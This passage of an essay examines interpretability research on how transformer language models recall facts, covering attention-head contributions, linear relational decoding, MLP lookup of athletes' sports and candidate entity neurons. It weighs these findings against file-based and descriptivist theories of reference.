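For roughly three in ten prompts, no attention layer in GPT-2 ranked the answer first. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) offer an explanation in *Summing Up The Facts*. They argue that the model extracts a fact by adding up several partial answers, most of which would not be enough alone. They worked mainly with the model Pythia-2.8b and 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

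The method relies on the residual stream being a sum. The model's final scores for tokens, called logits, depend almost linearly on that sum, so one can calculate how much each component adds to the logit of "basketball". A head's output is also a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so one can divide the head's contribution between the subject and the relation.

This revealed four kinds of contributor. Subject heads draw mainly on the subject and add its attributes. Relation heads draw mainly on the relation and add many possible answers to it, such as a range of sports, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last position also raise the logits of many possible answers. Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18% of the correct answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP layers, excluding several components that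 lowered the logit.

For the Michael Jordan prompt, one mixed head in layer 22 made these contributions:

| Token | From "Michael Jordan" | From "plays the sport of" | Total from this head |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | below 0.327 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The totals differ slightly from the sums because the head also draws on other tokens. If the head had read only the relation, "games" would have come first. The contribution from Jordan's name puts "basketball" ahead by 0.073, but it is not very specific, since it also adds 0.354 to "football" and 0.336 to "soccer". This head seems to get little more from Jordan's vector than that he is an athlete, with a slight leaning towards basketball. The model's answer is reliable because other components also favor "basketball", including a subject head in the same layer that adds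 to no other sport.

Subject heads also add attributes unrelated to the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still add "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues describe as misfiring. The earlier comparison to a clerk who reads out one line of a record is too simple. Subject heads add several attributes at once while other heads promote many countries, and the model outputs the answer with the strongest combined support. This fits a file whose entries all come out together and a bundle of active traits equally well.

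Subjects outside a head's usual range are more informative. One subject head yields "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "tennis" for Roger Federer. For the Colosseum it yields "fight", and for Stephen Hawking it yields nothing with more than 1% confidence. The Colosseum result makes sense if the head responds to a direction for physical contests that the Colosseum's vector shares with athletes' vectors. A stored list of athletes and their sports should have no entry for a Roman amphitheatre. So for this head, the information probably lies in the subject's vector, in a form common to many subjects. A head that usually supplies countries yields "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, presumably because of his surname.

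How much each type of head contributes depends on the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct effect of the subject heads, the model's loss, a measure of its error, rose by 17% for prompts about sports but by 250% for prompts about the country a landmark is in. Removing the mixed heads raised it by 346% for sports and 375% for countries. In a larger model, Pythia-6.9b, they found a head that supplied the right sport while drawing only on the relation's tokens. It could do this because facts about the player had already moved to those tokens. When they cut those tokens off from the subject, the head produced the same set of sports for every player. So in larger models, an experiment that alters only the last subject token may leave copies of the subject's attributes elsewhere.

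They also connect their results to the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to complete "B is A". The path they describe runs from the vector for A to the output B, and training on "A is B" would strengthen that path without creating one from B to A. They regard this as only suggestive evidence. If they are right, a model that learns "Beats Music is owned by Apple" stores the fact under Beats Music but not under Apple, whereas Strawson's machine would have written it on both cards.

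### Reading attributes with a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one simple formula could replace everything the model does between the subject's vector and the answer. For a relation *r* and a subject vector **s** taken from a middle layer, their formula is:

LRE(**s**) = β *W*ᵣ **s** + *b*ᵣ

The formula's output approximates the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. The researchers obtained *W*ᵣ without training, by calculating how a small change in **s** would change the final vector for each of eight example subjects and averaging the results. *b*ᵣ is an average offset, the same for every subject, and β is a constant above 1 that corrects a tendency to underestimate the change.

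The researchers applied the formula to new subjects and counted how often it gave the same top token as the full model. They tested 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, and for 48% of them the formula recovered the answer for most subjects. It did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its predictions more than 6% of the time. The formula performed much worse when applied to embeddings, before enrichment, which agrees with what Geva and colleagues found by patching.

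The formula also works in reverse. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". By inverting *W*ᵣ, Hernandez and colleagues calculated what to add to Davis's vector to make the model answer "guitar", as it does for Cat Stevens. In the relations they examined in detail, such edits worked about as well as replacing the first subject's whole vector with the second's. This is evidence that the model uses the information the formula extracts.

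In a further test, the researchers gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence a third time for the model to complete. The model gave the true answer in only 2% of cases, but when the researchers applied the formula to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54%. So the name often brings up the stored fact even when the prompt contradicts it. This is what we would expect from file retrieval, although a weighted cluster of descriptions can also tolerate a single false statement.

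A matrix *W*ᵣ calculated from eight musicians correctly reads the instruments of many others. But *W*ᵣ comes from the model's own weights, which include any pairings of subjects and attributes that the heads hold, so it could already contain pairings for musicians who were not among the eight. The formula's success therefore does not show that the contents lie in the subject's vector.

A toy model can separate the two possibilities. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied a single-layer transformer that memorises random facts about *N* subjects under *R* relations. They proved that vectors whose dimension is proportional to *R* log *N* are enough if each subject's vector consists of its *R* attributes and a small MLP selects the one for the given relation. Models trained on such facts arrived at a similar arrangement. When they froze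 the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors for an entirely different set of facts, it still selected the right answers, so it had learned how to select attributes and stored no facts itself. In the alternative design, subjects have arbitrary vectors and the weights pair them with their attributes, so the number of weights has to grow with the number of facts.

In the mathematical construction, a subject's vector represents only the subject's attributes, so two subjects with all the same attributes would have the same vector, as on a description theory. But the model gets that vector by looking up the subject's token in a table where each token has its own row, regardless of the row's contents. The lookup therefore resembles retrieving a file by its number, although the file contains a description. Large language models have no such row for a name like "Beats Music", which spans several tokens,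 so their early layers have to produce the subject's vector instead. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the same structure may emerge at intermediate layers.

### Later models, other languages and particular relations

The main outline also holds in newer models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the subject's vector usually contains all the information needed for the answer by the early-middle layers, although more than one set of layers can supply this information.

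*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) revises the account of what makes a fact easy to read. In OLMo-3-7B, the linear formula matches the model's answers 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries but only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. To investigate this unevenness, the researchers built a similar readout from a neutral prompt, a name followed by "is known for", which contains no information about any particular relation. They then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's answers to specific questions. Across 28 relations, the ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the formula's success. The correlation was positive in all seven models they tested, though only 0.43 in GPT-J. They attribute the formula's uneven success to salience, since a country's vector makes its capital prominent but a person's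 vector rarely does the same for the father's name.

For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they also combined the formula's constant term for "capital" with its subject term for "largest city". This hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original formula, while the constant term alone gave none. So the subject term supplies much the same information whichever relation is asked about, and the constant term determines which answer the formula gives.

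In this study, relations whose subjects have a high attributes rate did not fit the linear formula better. The correlation was −0.40 in OLMo-3-7B and was not appreciably above zero in any of the seven models. A subject's vector can evidently contain many words connected with the subject without making a particular fact about it easy to extract.

Rohweder and colleagues are more cautious about individual facts, for which their readout is a much weaker guide. One reason is that the vector may represent the wrong entity. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for handling whistleblowing. The last few tokens of a name seem to matter most. Rohweder and colleagues also cite *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which found that linearity varies with the model, the layer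 and the wording of the relation. Failing to read a fact linearly in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

To study how the relation steers extraction, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, recorded what each attention head adds just before the answer in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the relation from these recordings. With five relations to choose from, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 65% when they used only what the heads had drawn from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore reaches the last position from elsewhere in the prompt, as the knockout experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J also indicated.

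With 16 relations the results became uneven. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers' combined score for precision and recall ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". The classifiers relied on fewer heads for the relations they identified most precisely, and these relations tended to have fewer possible answers. A classifier can use information that the model doesn't, but *Paths Not Taken* (2025) gives causal evidence that the heads involved differ by relation. Patching showed that one group of heads matters most when a model names a book's language, and a different group when it classifies an animal. Removing the five most important English heads barely changed wrong answers in other languages, so the model had failed to use those heads in those cases.

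Multilingual models fit the original account even less well. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied three such models in ten languages. In one experiment, they took the vector at the end of an English prompt such as "France's capital is" and patched it into a Spanish prompt about Germany, "La capital de Alemania es". At certain layers, the model then tended to answer correctly for the subject of the Spanish prompt, but in English (here, "Berlin"). The patched vector must have contained the relation and the output language but not yet an answer, and the model combined it with a subject vector built from Spanish text.

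The subject's vector is therefore largely independent of language, but extraction is not. One query can read the vectors for both "Germany" and "Alemania". This would happen if both names retrieved the same file, but also if they called up the same language-neutral properties (a country, in Europe, with a certain capital).

Fierro and colleagues also found exceptions to this pattern. In all three models, information from tokens outside the subject still matters in later layers, so it does not strictly come first. In two of them, XGLM and EuroLLM, the MLP layers at the last position extract the answer in most languages, but attention does most of the extraction in English. Causal tracing on XGLM did not reveal the early MLP stage that other models have at the last subject token.

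### How each account explains the steps

Both accounts can describe the whole process, and for most steps the evidence does not favour either.

| Step | File retrieval | Description matching | Better fit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name's tokens combine at the last subject token | The model assembles an entity key | The model assembles a cue for a set of traits | Both equally |
| Early MLP layers add attributes | The key gives access to the file's entries | Traits accumulate and form the description | Both equally |
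| The relation reaches the last position | It determines which entry counts | It determines which trait counts | Both equally |
| Subject heads add attributes that nobody asked for | Several entries come out together | All the active traits have an effect | Both equally |
| One head or formula works for many subjects | Different files record facts in the same format | Subjects share the traits themselves | Description matching, slightly |
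| A head's weights pair a subject with an attribute | The key leads to contents stored in the reader | The pairing must depend on the subject's traits | File retrieval, if the pairing is specific to one individual |

The advantage for description matching is slight because Strawson's cards could also use a common vocabulary. Two players' cards may both say "baseball", and a reader that recognises the word will understand it on either card. The advantage for file retrieval depends on the name belonging to only one subject, and many of the known pairings do not meet that condition. Thousands of people have "Sven" or "van" in their names, and even "iPod" names a whole line of products.

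The two accounts differ over the term *k*, which is what remains of the subject's vector after every attribute is subtracted. In file retrieval, *k* identifies the individual, and pairings in the heads' weights would make use of it. In description matching, either *k* doesn't exist or later layers don't use it. When Geva and colleagues replaced a subject's vector with an earlier version, they changed *k*, if it exists, together with all the attributes. When Hernandez and colleagues turned Miles Davis into a guitarist, they changed the part of the vector that carries the instrument, and counted the edit as a success if the model answered "guitar". A test of *k* would need to keep the attributes fixed while exchanging whatever else distinguishes one subject from another.

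## Whether the early layers look up or match

Without a direct test of *k*, the order of events in the early MLP layers provides indirect evidence. In the file account, these layers identify the name before any attributes appear, while in the description account, attributes help identify the subject.

### One multiplication, two readings

In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Pierre Beckmann distinguishes feature combination from feature recall. In feature combination, many inputs produce one output, and the weights specify what to detect. The standard example is an image network that detects a circle by combining edges. In feature recall, one input brings out one or many outputs, and the weights specify what to retrieve. If the same network reads handwritten digits, "circle" might bring out 0, 6, 8 and 9, because the network learned in training, not from the image, that those digits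 usually contain one.

A single MLP layer can do both. Take an idealised neuron for Michael Jordan. The vector at "Jordan" contains "Michael" and "Jordan", each of which contributes 1 to the neuron, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5:

1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5

The layer sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's output weights are 4 for "basketball" and 2 for "Chicago", so it adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 units of "basketball" and 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit of "Chicago". For "Michael Jackson" the sum is 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the layer sets to zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

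It looks as though the input weights detect and the output weights retrieve. But the arithmetic alone does not establish this, since any matrix product allows both readings. Suppose the layer also has a neuron for the basketball player Tim Duncan, which is silent here:

| Neuron | Activation | Weight to "basketball" | Weight to "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 4 | 0 |

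The layer's output can be calculated by column or by row, with the same result. By column, each output combines the neurons according to a pattern of weights, so "basketball" receives (0.5 × 4) + (0 × 4) = 2 and "Chicago" receives (0.5 × 2) + (0 × 0) = 1. By row, each neuron retrieves its stored row, and the layer adds 0.5 × (4, 2) to 0 × (4, 0) to get (2, 1).

One could conclude that the distinction is only a matter of which reading we find useful. Beckmann takes that option seriously, but also proposes a measure that might give the distinction an empirical basis. With *w*ᵢₖ for the weight from input feature *i* to output feature *k*, the connectivity ratio is:

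CRₖ = maxᵢ |*w*ᵢₖ| / Σᵢ |*w*ᵢₖ|

If four inputs have weights of 4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the largest makes up 4 / 5 = 0.8 of the total, which suggests recall. If all four weights are 1.25, the ratio is 1.25 / 5 = 0.25, which suggests combination. The inputs have to be features rather than raw neurons, because one neuron often contributes to several features. Whether the ratio marks a real boundary in trained models is an open question. Beckmann suggests computing it for many outputs and checking whether the values fall into two separate groups.

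The ratio does not distinguish an output that needs many inputs together from one that any of many inputs can trigger. In the table, "basketball" scores 4 / 8 = 0.5, although either player's neuron would be enough to produce it. If the layer had neurons for 200 basketball players, the score would be 4 / 800 = 0.005, and a plain case of recall would look like very diffuse combination. Beckmann mentions a variant that scales the weights by the activations on a given prompt. This would help, because only Jordan's neuron is active and the score becomes 1.

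Even a perfect measure of recall would not show whether a name or a description triggers it. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews work that treats MLP layers as stores of key–value pairs, but that doesn't settle the question either, because a "key" in this sense is any input pattern, including a cluster of traits. Settling it requires finding out what the early layers of a real model respond to.

### From names to sports

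Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to do this neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model Pythia-2.8b assigned a probability above 50% to the correct sport (baseball, basketball or American football). Then they removed parts of the model as long as it could still identify the sport.

Three stages remained. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 bring the earlier tokens of the name to the last one. For a two-token name, the result is roughly the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. "Duncan" has a different vector in each role. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert the sum into a vector from which the sport is easy to read. The extraction heads come much later, the most important in layer 16. When the researchers replaced everything from that layer onwards with a fixed linear readout calculated from that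 head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

The early stages need very little context. The researchers removed all the text before the name and replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. They could still read the correct sport after layer 6 for 85% of the athletes.

Two results from the Google DeepMind team count against the simplest explanation of how five MLP layers do this, which is that they contain many neurons like the one for Michael Jordan, each of which recognises certain full names unaided and adds everything the model knows about those people. Such neurons would not depend on one another, but performance dropped significantly when the team cut the connections between the MLP layers. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The team measured how much each neuron contributed to nine facts the model knew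 about Jordan, including his league, his shirt number and his film *Space Jam*, and found that the contributions were almost uncorrelated from one fact to another. The only exception was a moderate correlation between the years of his NBA draft (1984) and an Olympics (1992).

Their most ingenious test measured how strongly a neuron responds to a full name beyond its response to the parts. With *E* for average activation:

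excess = *E*(Michael Jordan) − *E*(another first name + Jordan) − *E*(Michael + another surname) + *E*(neither)

For the idealised neuron, the excess is 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. Before the layer sets negative values to zero, it is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so all of the excess arises within the neuron itself. Among the real neurons that feed the head in layer 16 directly, the median share of the excess arising within the neuron was only about 23%, so most of the name recognition had already happened in earlier layers.

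The team's other hypothesis was "hash and lookup", in which the model first scrambles each name into an almost arbitrary code, unlike the code of any other name, and then pairs codes with sports. Such a code would be very close to a file number, since it would describe nothing about the player. Scrambling would avoid a problem that arises when a model only adds name tokens together. "Michael Jordan" plus "Tim Duncan" equals "Michael Duncan" plus "Tim Jordan", so a neuron that responds to both real players must also respond to at least one of the invented ones.

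In its pure form, this hypothesis also failed. Scrambled codes should contain no trace of the sport until the lookup begins, but a linear classifier's accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a marked jump between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling should also treat all names alike, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. A weaker version, in which these layers do some scrambling while also adding knowledge, may still be true. Most of the MLP layers' outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to losing the additive structure of the names. The team found this version extremely hard to falsify.

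One neuron in layer 5 was easier to interpret because it responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. It separates the two groups with a score of 89.3%, where 50% is chance. When the researchers fixed it at its average value, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies signs of baseball that are already in the vector. After the researchers removed the overlap between what it reads and what it boosts, the neuron still scored 83%, so it also responds to something else about these players.

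The Google DeepMind researchers judged that they had mostly failed to explain how the five layers work, and argued in a later post that this should not have been a surprise. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. When facts are arbitrary in this way, the intermediate steps need not correspond to any general property that a person would recognise, and a full explanation may just be the lookup table written out. The researchers allowed for some rules of thumb, such as a link between a name's cultural origin and a sport. *MLPs are Hebbians* cites findings that trained models store facts at the best rate that theory allows, up to a constant factor, which would leave little room for an arrangement with one neuron per person.

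More recent results on neurons are less discouraging. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a better method of tracing influence and found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features. Yona and colleagues report single neurons that give access to particular entities. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, constructed MLPs to hold chosen facts, but they say it is still unclear how trained models store facts.

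### The argument from the order of steps

Findings like these suggest an argument for file retrieval:

1. A name starts the process.
2. The model checks no attribute of the subject before it recognises the subject.
3. The attributes arrive afterwards.
4. So the attributes are contents that the model retrieves, and not the key with which it searches.

There is good evidence that a name starts the process, since the athletes' names were nearly enough by themselves. But this premise holds only when the prompt names the subject. Cárdenas Piepereit cites experiments in which a model works out, in its early layers, an entity that the question never names. A name is also not always a bare label, because some surnames contain clues about the sport before any lookup.

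There is a principled argument that no attribute comes into play before recognition. "Tim Duncan" contains hardly any of the man's traits, so a model that matched traits would first have to get them from the name, which would itself be a lookup. But the premise is too strong, because the sport is partly readable while the layers are still processing the name, and the baseball neuron responds to these early signs. The Google DeepMind team also noticed that the MLP in layer 1 seems to help later heads detect whether the name belongs to an athlete. That category is apparently available before layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, but it is unclear whether the model uses it in the search, since the same MLP had little effect on which sport the model produced.

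The moment of recognition is also hard to find. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions that indicate whether a subject is known. Strengthening the "known" direction made the heads that extract attributes attend more to the subject, and strengthening the "unknown" direction made them attend less. These directions act as a recognition signal, but they indicate whether the model knows the subject, and file retrieval requires a state that determines which subject it is.

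Hochman and colleagues tested whether a model reaches a state in which it can name the subject before recalling a fact about it. For each fact, they searched for a minimal path, a set of layers through which the subject's vector must pass before the model can give the answer. They then inserted the vector from each step of the path into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model write out the subject's name. The full name appeared for only 12.9% of the paths in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% in Qwen3 8B. In most cases, then, the model could give the answer without any detectable stage at which it could name the subject.

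This is a difficulty for the view that the model recognises the subject first and adds the attributes later, but it does not refute it. An entity key has to give access to facts, and it could do so without letting the model spell out the name in a different prompt. Still, defenders of the file-retrieval view cannot claim that researchers have observed a separate recognition stage.

As for the attributes arriving afterwards, Geva and colleagues' knockouts do show early MLP layers adding them at the last subject token. Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's vector was ready to yield a given fact after layer 4.6 on average in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. The finished vector was often not enough, though. When later layers received only that vector, and everything before it came from a different subject, the model failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen. Later tokens must also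 draw on unfinished versions of the subject's vector, so the model does not first complete a file and then start reading it. (*Relation Before Entity* (2026) confirms for four model architectures that the relation takes effect at the last position before the subject does, but this has no bearing on how the subject's own vector forms.)

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the model performs a single search. If it performs several in a row, an attribute retrieved by one search can be the key for the next. Arora and colleagues describe such a sequence for questions about the capital of the state in which a city lies. Small sets of neurons map the city to its state, and the state then determines the capital. Those questions require two steps, but a model could also take two steps when the question doesn't require them. For example, it might retrieve "NBA" from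 "Michael Jordan", and then "basketball" from "NBA". The second step would work just as well for an NBA referee, so it would be description matching on a small scale.

The experiment with nine facts provides some evidence that the model did not reach Jordan's sport by way of his league. If it had, neurons that matter for the league should also matter for the sport, but the correlation between them was very low. Disabling one neuron at a time is a weak test, though, when many neurons contribute to the same fact. A better test would change an early attribute and leave the name alone, for example by replacing the first traces of basketball in Tim Duncan's vector with traces of baseball after layer 3. If the later layers then add a baseball team, they use the sport to select the team, but if they still add the San Antonio Spurs, they do not.

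The order of steps supports the view that a name starts the search, but does not rule out that partial matches guide it after that.

### Descriptions that mention the name

A descriptivist, someone who defends description matching, can accept that the name starts the search but reply that the name supplies a description, "the bearer of this name". Being called "Beats Music" is a property of Beats Music like any other.

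Kripke objected to a similar proposal, that "Socrates" means "the man called 'Socrates'". If someone asks whom we refer to by that name, the answer is "the man we refer to by that name", which picks out nobody. Kripke therefore required that the properties that fix a name's reference not presuppose that reference. A descriptivist can escape the circle by appealing to other speakers, as in "the company that the writers of the training text called 'Beats Music'". But the reference then depends on how those writers used the name, and relational theorists already say that the history of that use fixes reference.

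The circularity objection concerns what a name stands for. It doesn't undermine the descriptivist's reply as a claim about mechanism, because searching a database for the record with "Beats Music" in its name field is not circular. The file theorist can answer instead that a property works exactly as a file number does if it reveals nothing about what the subject is like and decides the search whatever other information the model has about the subject. A descriptivist who relies on such a property has accepted the file theorist's mechanism and merely calls it a description. It is also doubtful that the early layers represent the property of bearing a name, which depends on what people call things, since the idealised neuron responds only to "Michael" followed by "Jordan".

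The two accounts do disagree if the name is one property in a weighted cluster. In the earlier example of a cluster with three errors, Spotify scored 10 and Beats Music scored 4. If we add the property of being called "Beats Music", with weight *w*, Beats Music scores 4 + *w* and wins if *w* is greater than 6. The other weights add up to 10, so if *w* is greater than 10, Beats Music wins however many errors the cluster contains. For names, then, file retrieval is description matching with one large enough weight, and the two accounts differ by degree. Researchers need to measure how much contrary information it takes to override a name.

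Other names for the same subject are also a problem for this reply. Yona and colleagues report single neurons that keep responding to an entity across aliases, misspellings and languages. The description "the bearer of this name" doesn't explain that, because the name changes each time. A descriptivist would need a list of names and something that groups them together.

### Only a bundle of properties

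Another reply is that, however the model found the information, later heads read a vector made up of properties. Suppose the vector at "Einstein" is a sum of directions for being a physicist, being born in Germany and being famous. The model is then, the argument goes, dealing with whoever has those properties. Two findings fit this argument because neither calculation refers to an individual. In the sports readout, one fixed linear formula works for all the athletes, and Chughtai and colleagues found a head that produces "fight" for the Colosseum.

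The file theorist can answer that people consult files to read properties from them. Cappelen and Dever note that a file is still not about whichever object fits its contents. A doctor who reads a blood group from a patient's record is not looking for someone with that blood group. A file also lasts, whereas the vector at "Einstein" exists only while the model processes one prompt. Beckmann suggests that active features resemble the beliefs a person has in mind at the moment, and that associations in the weights resemble beliefs a person holds without thinking of them. On this picture, the file is in the weights, and the bundle that the heads read is a temporary copy of some of its entries.

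A descriptivist might respond that heads also use properties to decide where to read. For example, the MLP in layer 1 seems to help them detect athletes. In a prompt with only one athlete, "athlete" is enough to find the right token. But if the prompt mentions Tim Duncan and a baseball player and asks about Duncan's sport, the head needs something that distinguishes the two men. This could be an entity key, but it could also be the name or just the position of the token.

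The vector contains more than facts about the subject. The Google DeepMind team found that properties such as having the first name George survive through the layers that look up the sport. Later heads can apparently use such traces, as the country head did with Michael Jordan's surname. Heads therefore read only a bundle of properties if names count as properties, and in that case the description refers back to whoever bears the name.

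To defeat the argument from the bundle, a file theorist would have to show that later components use something peculiar to one individual to get facts that they could not get from shared attributes. The Google DeepMind team came close to testing this. They removed from each athlete's vector every component in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, roughly 1,500 of them in a space of 2,560 dimensions. They checked whether the baseball neuron could still pick out baseball players from what was left, and it scored about 60%, clearly above chance. This at first looked like evidence that the neuron used information peculiar to each player, but the team later realised that the subtraction could have left part of a common "plays baseball" direction behind, because 1,500 noisy vectors need not capture that direction completely. The experiment therefore could not show whether the neuron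 was responding to traces of the individual or of baseball.

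## Whether each entity has its own key

Traces of an individual would be easier to find if the entity key were a single neuron, because a researcher can turn one neuron up or down without adjusting the rest of the network. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", neurons that each respond to only one particular person. Yona and colleagues looked for equivalent neurons, which they call entity cells, in seven language models.

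### Finding the neuron

They chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions derived from the database Wikidata. The list has 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 other entries, many of them films. For each entity they wrote short prompts that keep the name and vary the topic, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last subject token. Some neurons are more active than others on any text, so they compared each activation with that neuron's average, μ, and standard deviation, σ, on 399 generic prompts:

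*z* = (activation − μ) / σ

They then gave each neuron a stability score:

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

The mean and standard deviation of *z* are calculated across the prompts about one entity. A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if it is very active at the name and about equally active whatever the topic. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

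In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. Yona and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture forces this result. Their score may make it more likely, though, because the score is higher for neurons whose activity hardly changes with the rest of the prompt, and in the lowest layers the vector at the name has taken in very little of that text. Of the 200 neurons in the full list, 16 are in layer 0, and none of those 16 passed the later test of whether the neuron matters for recall.

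Yona and colleagues are also unclear about how many prompts the search used. They give a figure of two per entity in their limitations and their list of settings. But their appendix lists 100 topics as the full set for their runs, and their description of the set-up mentions two only for the questions that test recall. They may have drawn two of the 100 topics for each entity, or the figure of two may apply only to the recall questions.

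The difference matters because the score divides by variation. Suppose one neuron has *z*-values of 10 and 12 on two prompts, and another has 3.00 and 3.02. The first scores 11² / 1 = 121. The second scores 3.01² / 0.01, or about 906, only because its two values happen to be close. Qwen2.5-7B has more than half a million MLP neurons, so many would have such close values across two prompts by chance, but hardly any would across 100. In the experiments that follow, the search often found neurons with a real effect, so luck can't explain most of the list. But the search may have picked the wrong neuron for some entities.

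### Turning the neuron down and up

To test whether a candidate neuron matters, the researchers multiplied its activation by numbers from 1, which changes nothing, down to −3. The candidate for Barack Obama is neuron 10941 in layer 2. At −3, a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. The model still continued the prompts fluently. For 131 of the 200 candidates, changing the activation in this way harmed recall of the candidate's own entity without destabilising the model.

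Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons are necessary for recall. But a multiplier of −3 makes a neuron subtract three times what it normally adds, which pushes the vector away from Obama. If the model has other ways of recognising the name, recall might survive removing the neuron but still fail under this reversal. Fixing the neuron at zero, or at its average value, is a better test of necessity.

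The opposite experiment is more impressive. The researchers used questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", with the letter X in place of the name. They inserted the average vector for all the entities at X, then set the Obama neuron to a value based on its activity in prompts that name Obama. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

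When the question included the real name, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly by this standard, so the injection was tested on those 109. Setting the right neuron produced a correct answer for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for the average vector with another entity's neuron. Using several top-ranked neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of 79.

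This comes closer than any earlier experiment to testing for a key separate from the contents, because the researchers changed one number at X and the model answered as if it had read "Barack Obama". The test was generous in some respects, however. With *m* for the neuron's average activation and *v* for its activation when the prompt names the entity, the injected value was:

*m* + α(*v* − *m*)

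At α = 1, the neuron's activation has its natural value. The researchers tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity, so some successes may depend on activations that the model never produces on its own. They acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic. The average vector also helps, probably because it already marks X as something well known, so the neuron only has to identify which well-known thing X is.

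The test also provides little evidence about whether a neuron opens a whole file. There were at most two questions per entity, so if the 109 questions cover those 79 entities, 49 of the entities had only one. The model could also answer one question about Obama's wife correctly if the neuron supplied part of the file's contents itself, adding "Michelle" directly to the vector as the idealised Michael Jordan neuron added "basketball" and "Chicago". One could test this by injecting the neuron and knocking out the later MLP layers at X. If the neuron is a key, it would no longer work, because those layers could not add the attributes. If it adds the attributes itself, it would still have an effect.

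The Google DeepMind team's results on Michael Jordan give some reason for doubt. In Pythia-2.8b, a neuron's contribution to one fact about him said almost nothing about its contribution to another, whereas an entity cell should matter for all nine facts. The two results come from different models, and the choice of model makes a large difference here. Yona and colleagues repeated both tests in other families of models, again starting from the 200 entities, with these results:

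| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test | Of these, passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The best result outside the Qwen family came from OLMo-7B, but it was less selective, because suppressing a neuron also harmed recall of the control entity. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, had early candidates for all 200 entities, but only 42 passed the filters for the injection test. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Further training therefore left most of these neurons in place, but this isn't independent evidence for them, because the two versions share most of what they learned.

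### An individual or a name

Yona and colleagues believe that the neurons encode an entity's identity rather than the spelling of its name. When they repeated the search with misspellings and other phrasings of "Barack Obama", most variants led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its expanded form both led to neuron 11955 in layer 2, and "Paris" led to neuron 231 in layer 1 in several languages and scripts. A detector for one string of letters could not recognize such different forms. In the four models outside the Qwen family, though, variants led to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time.

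Their own list of neurons points the other way. It contains several entities whose names overlap:

| Shorter name | Its neuron | Longer name | Its neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
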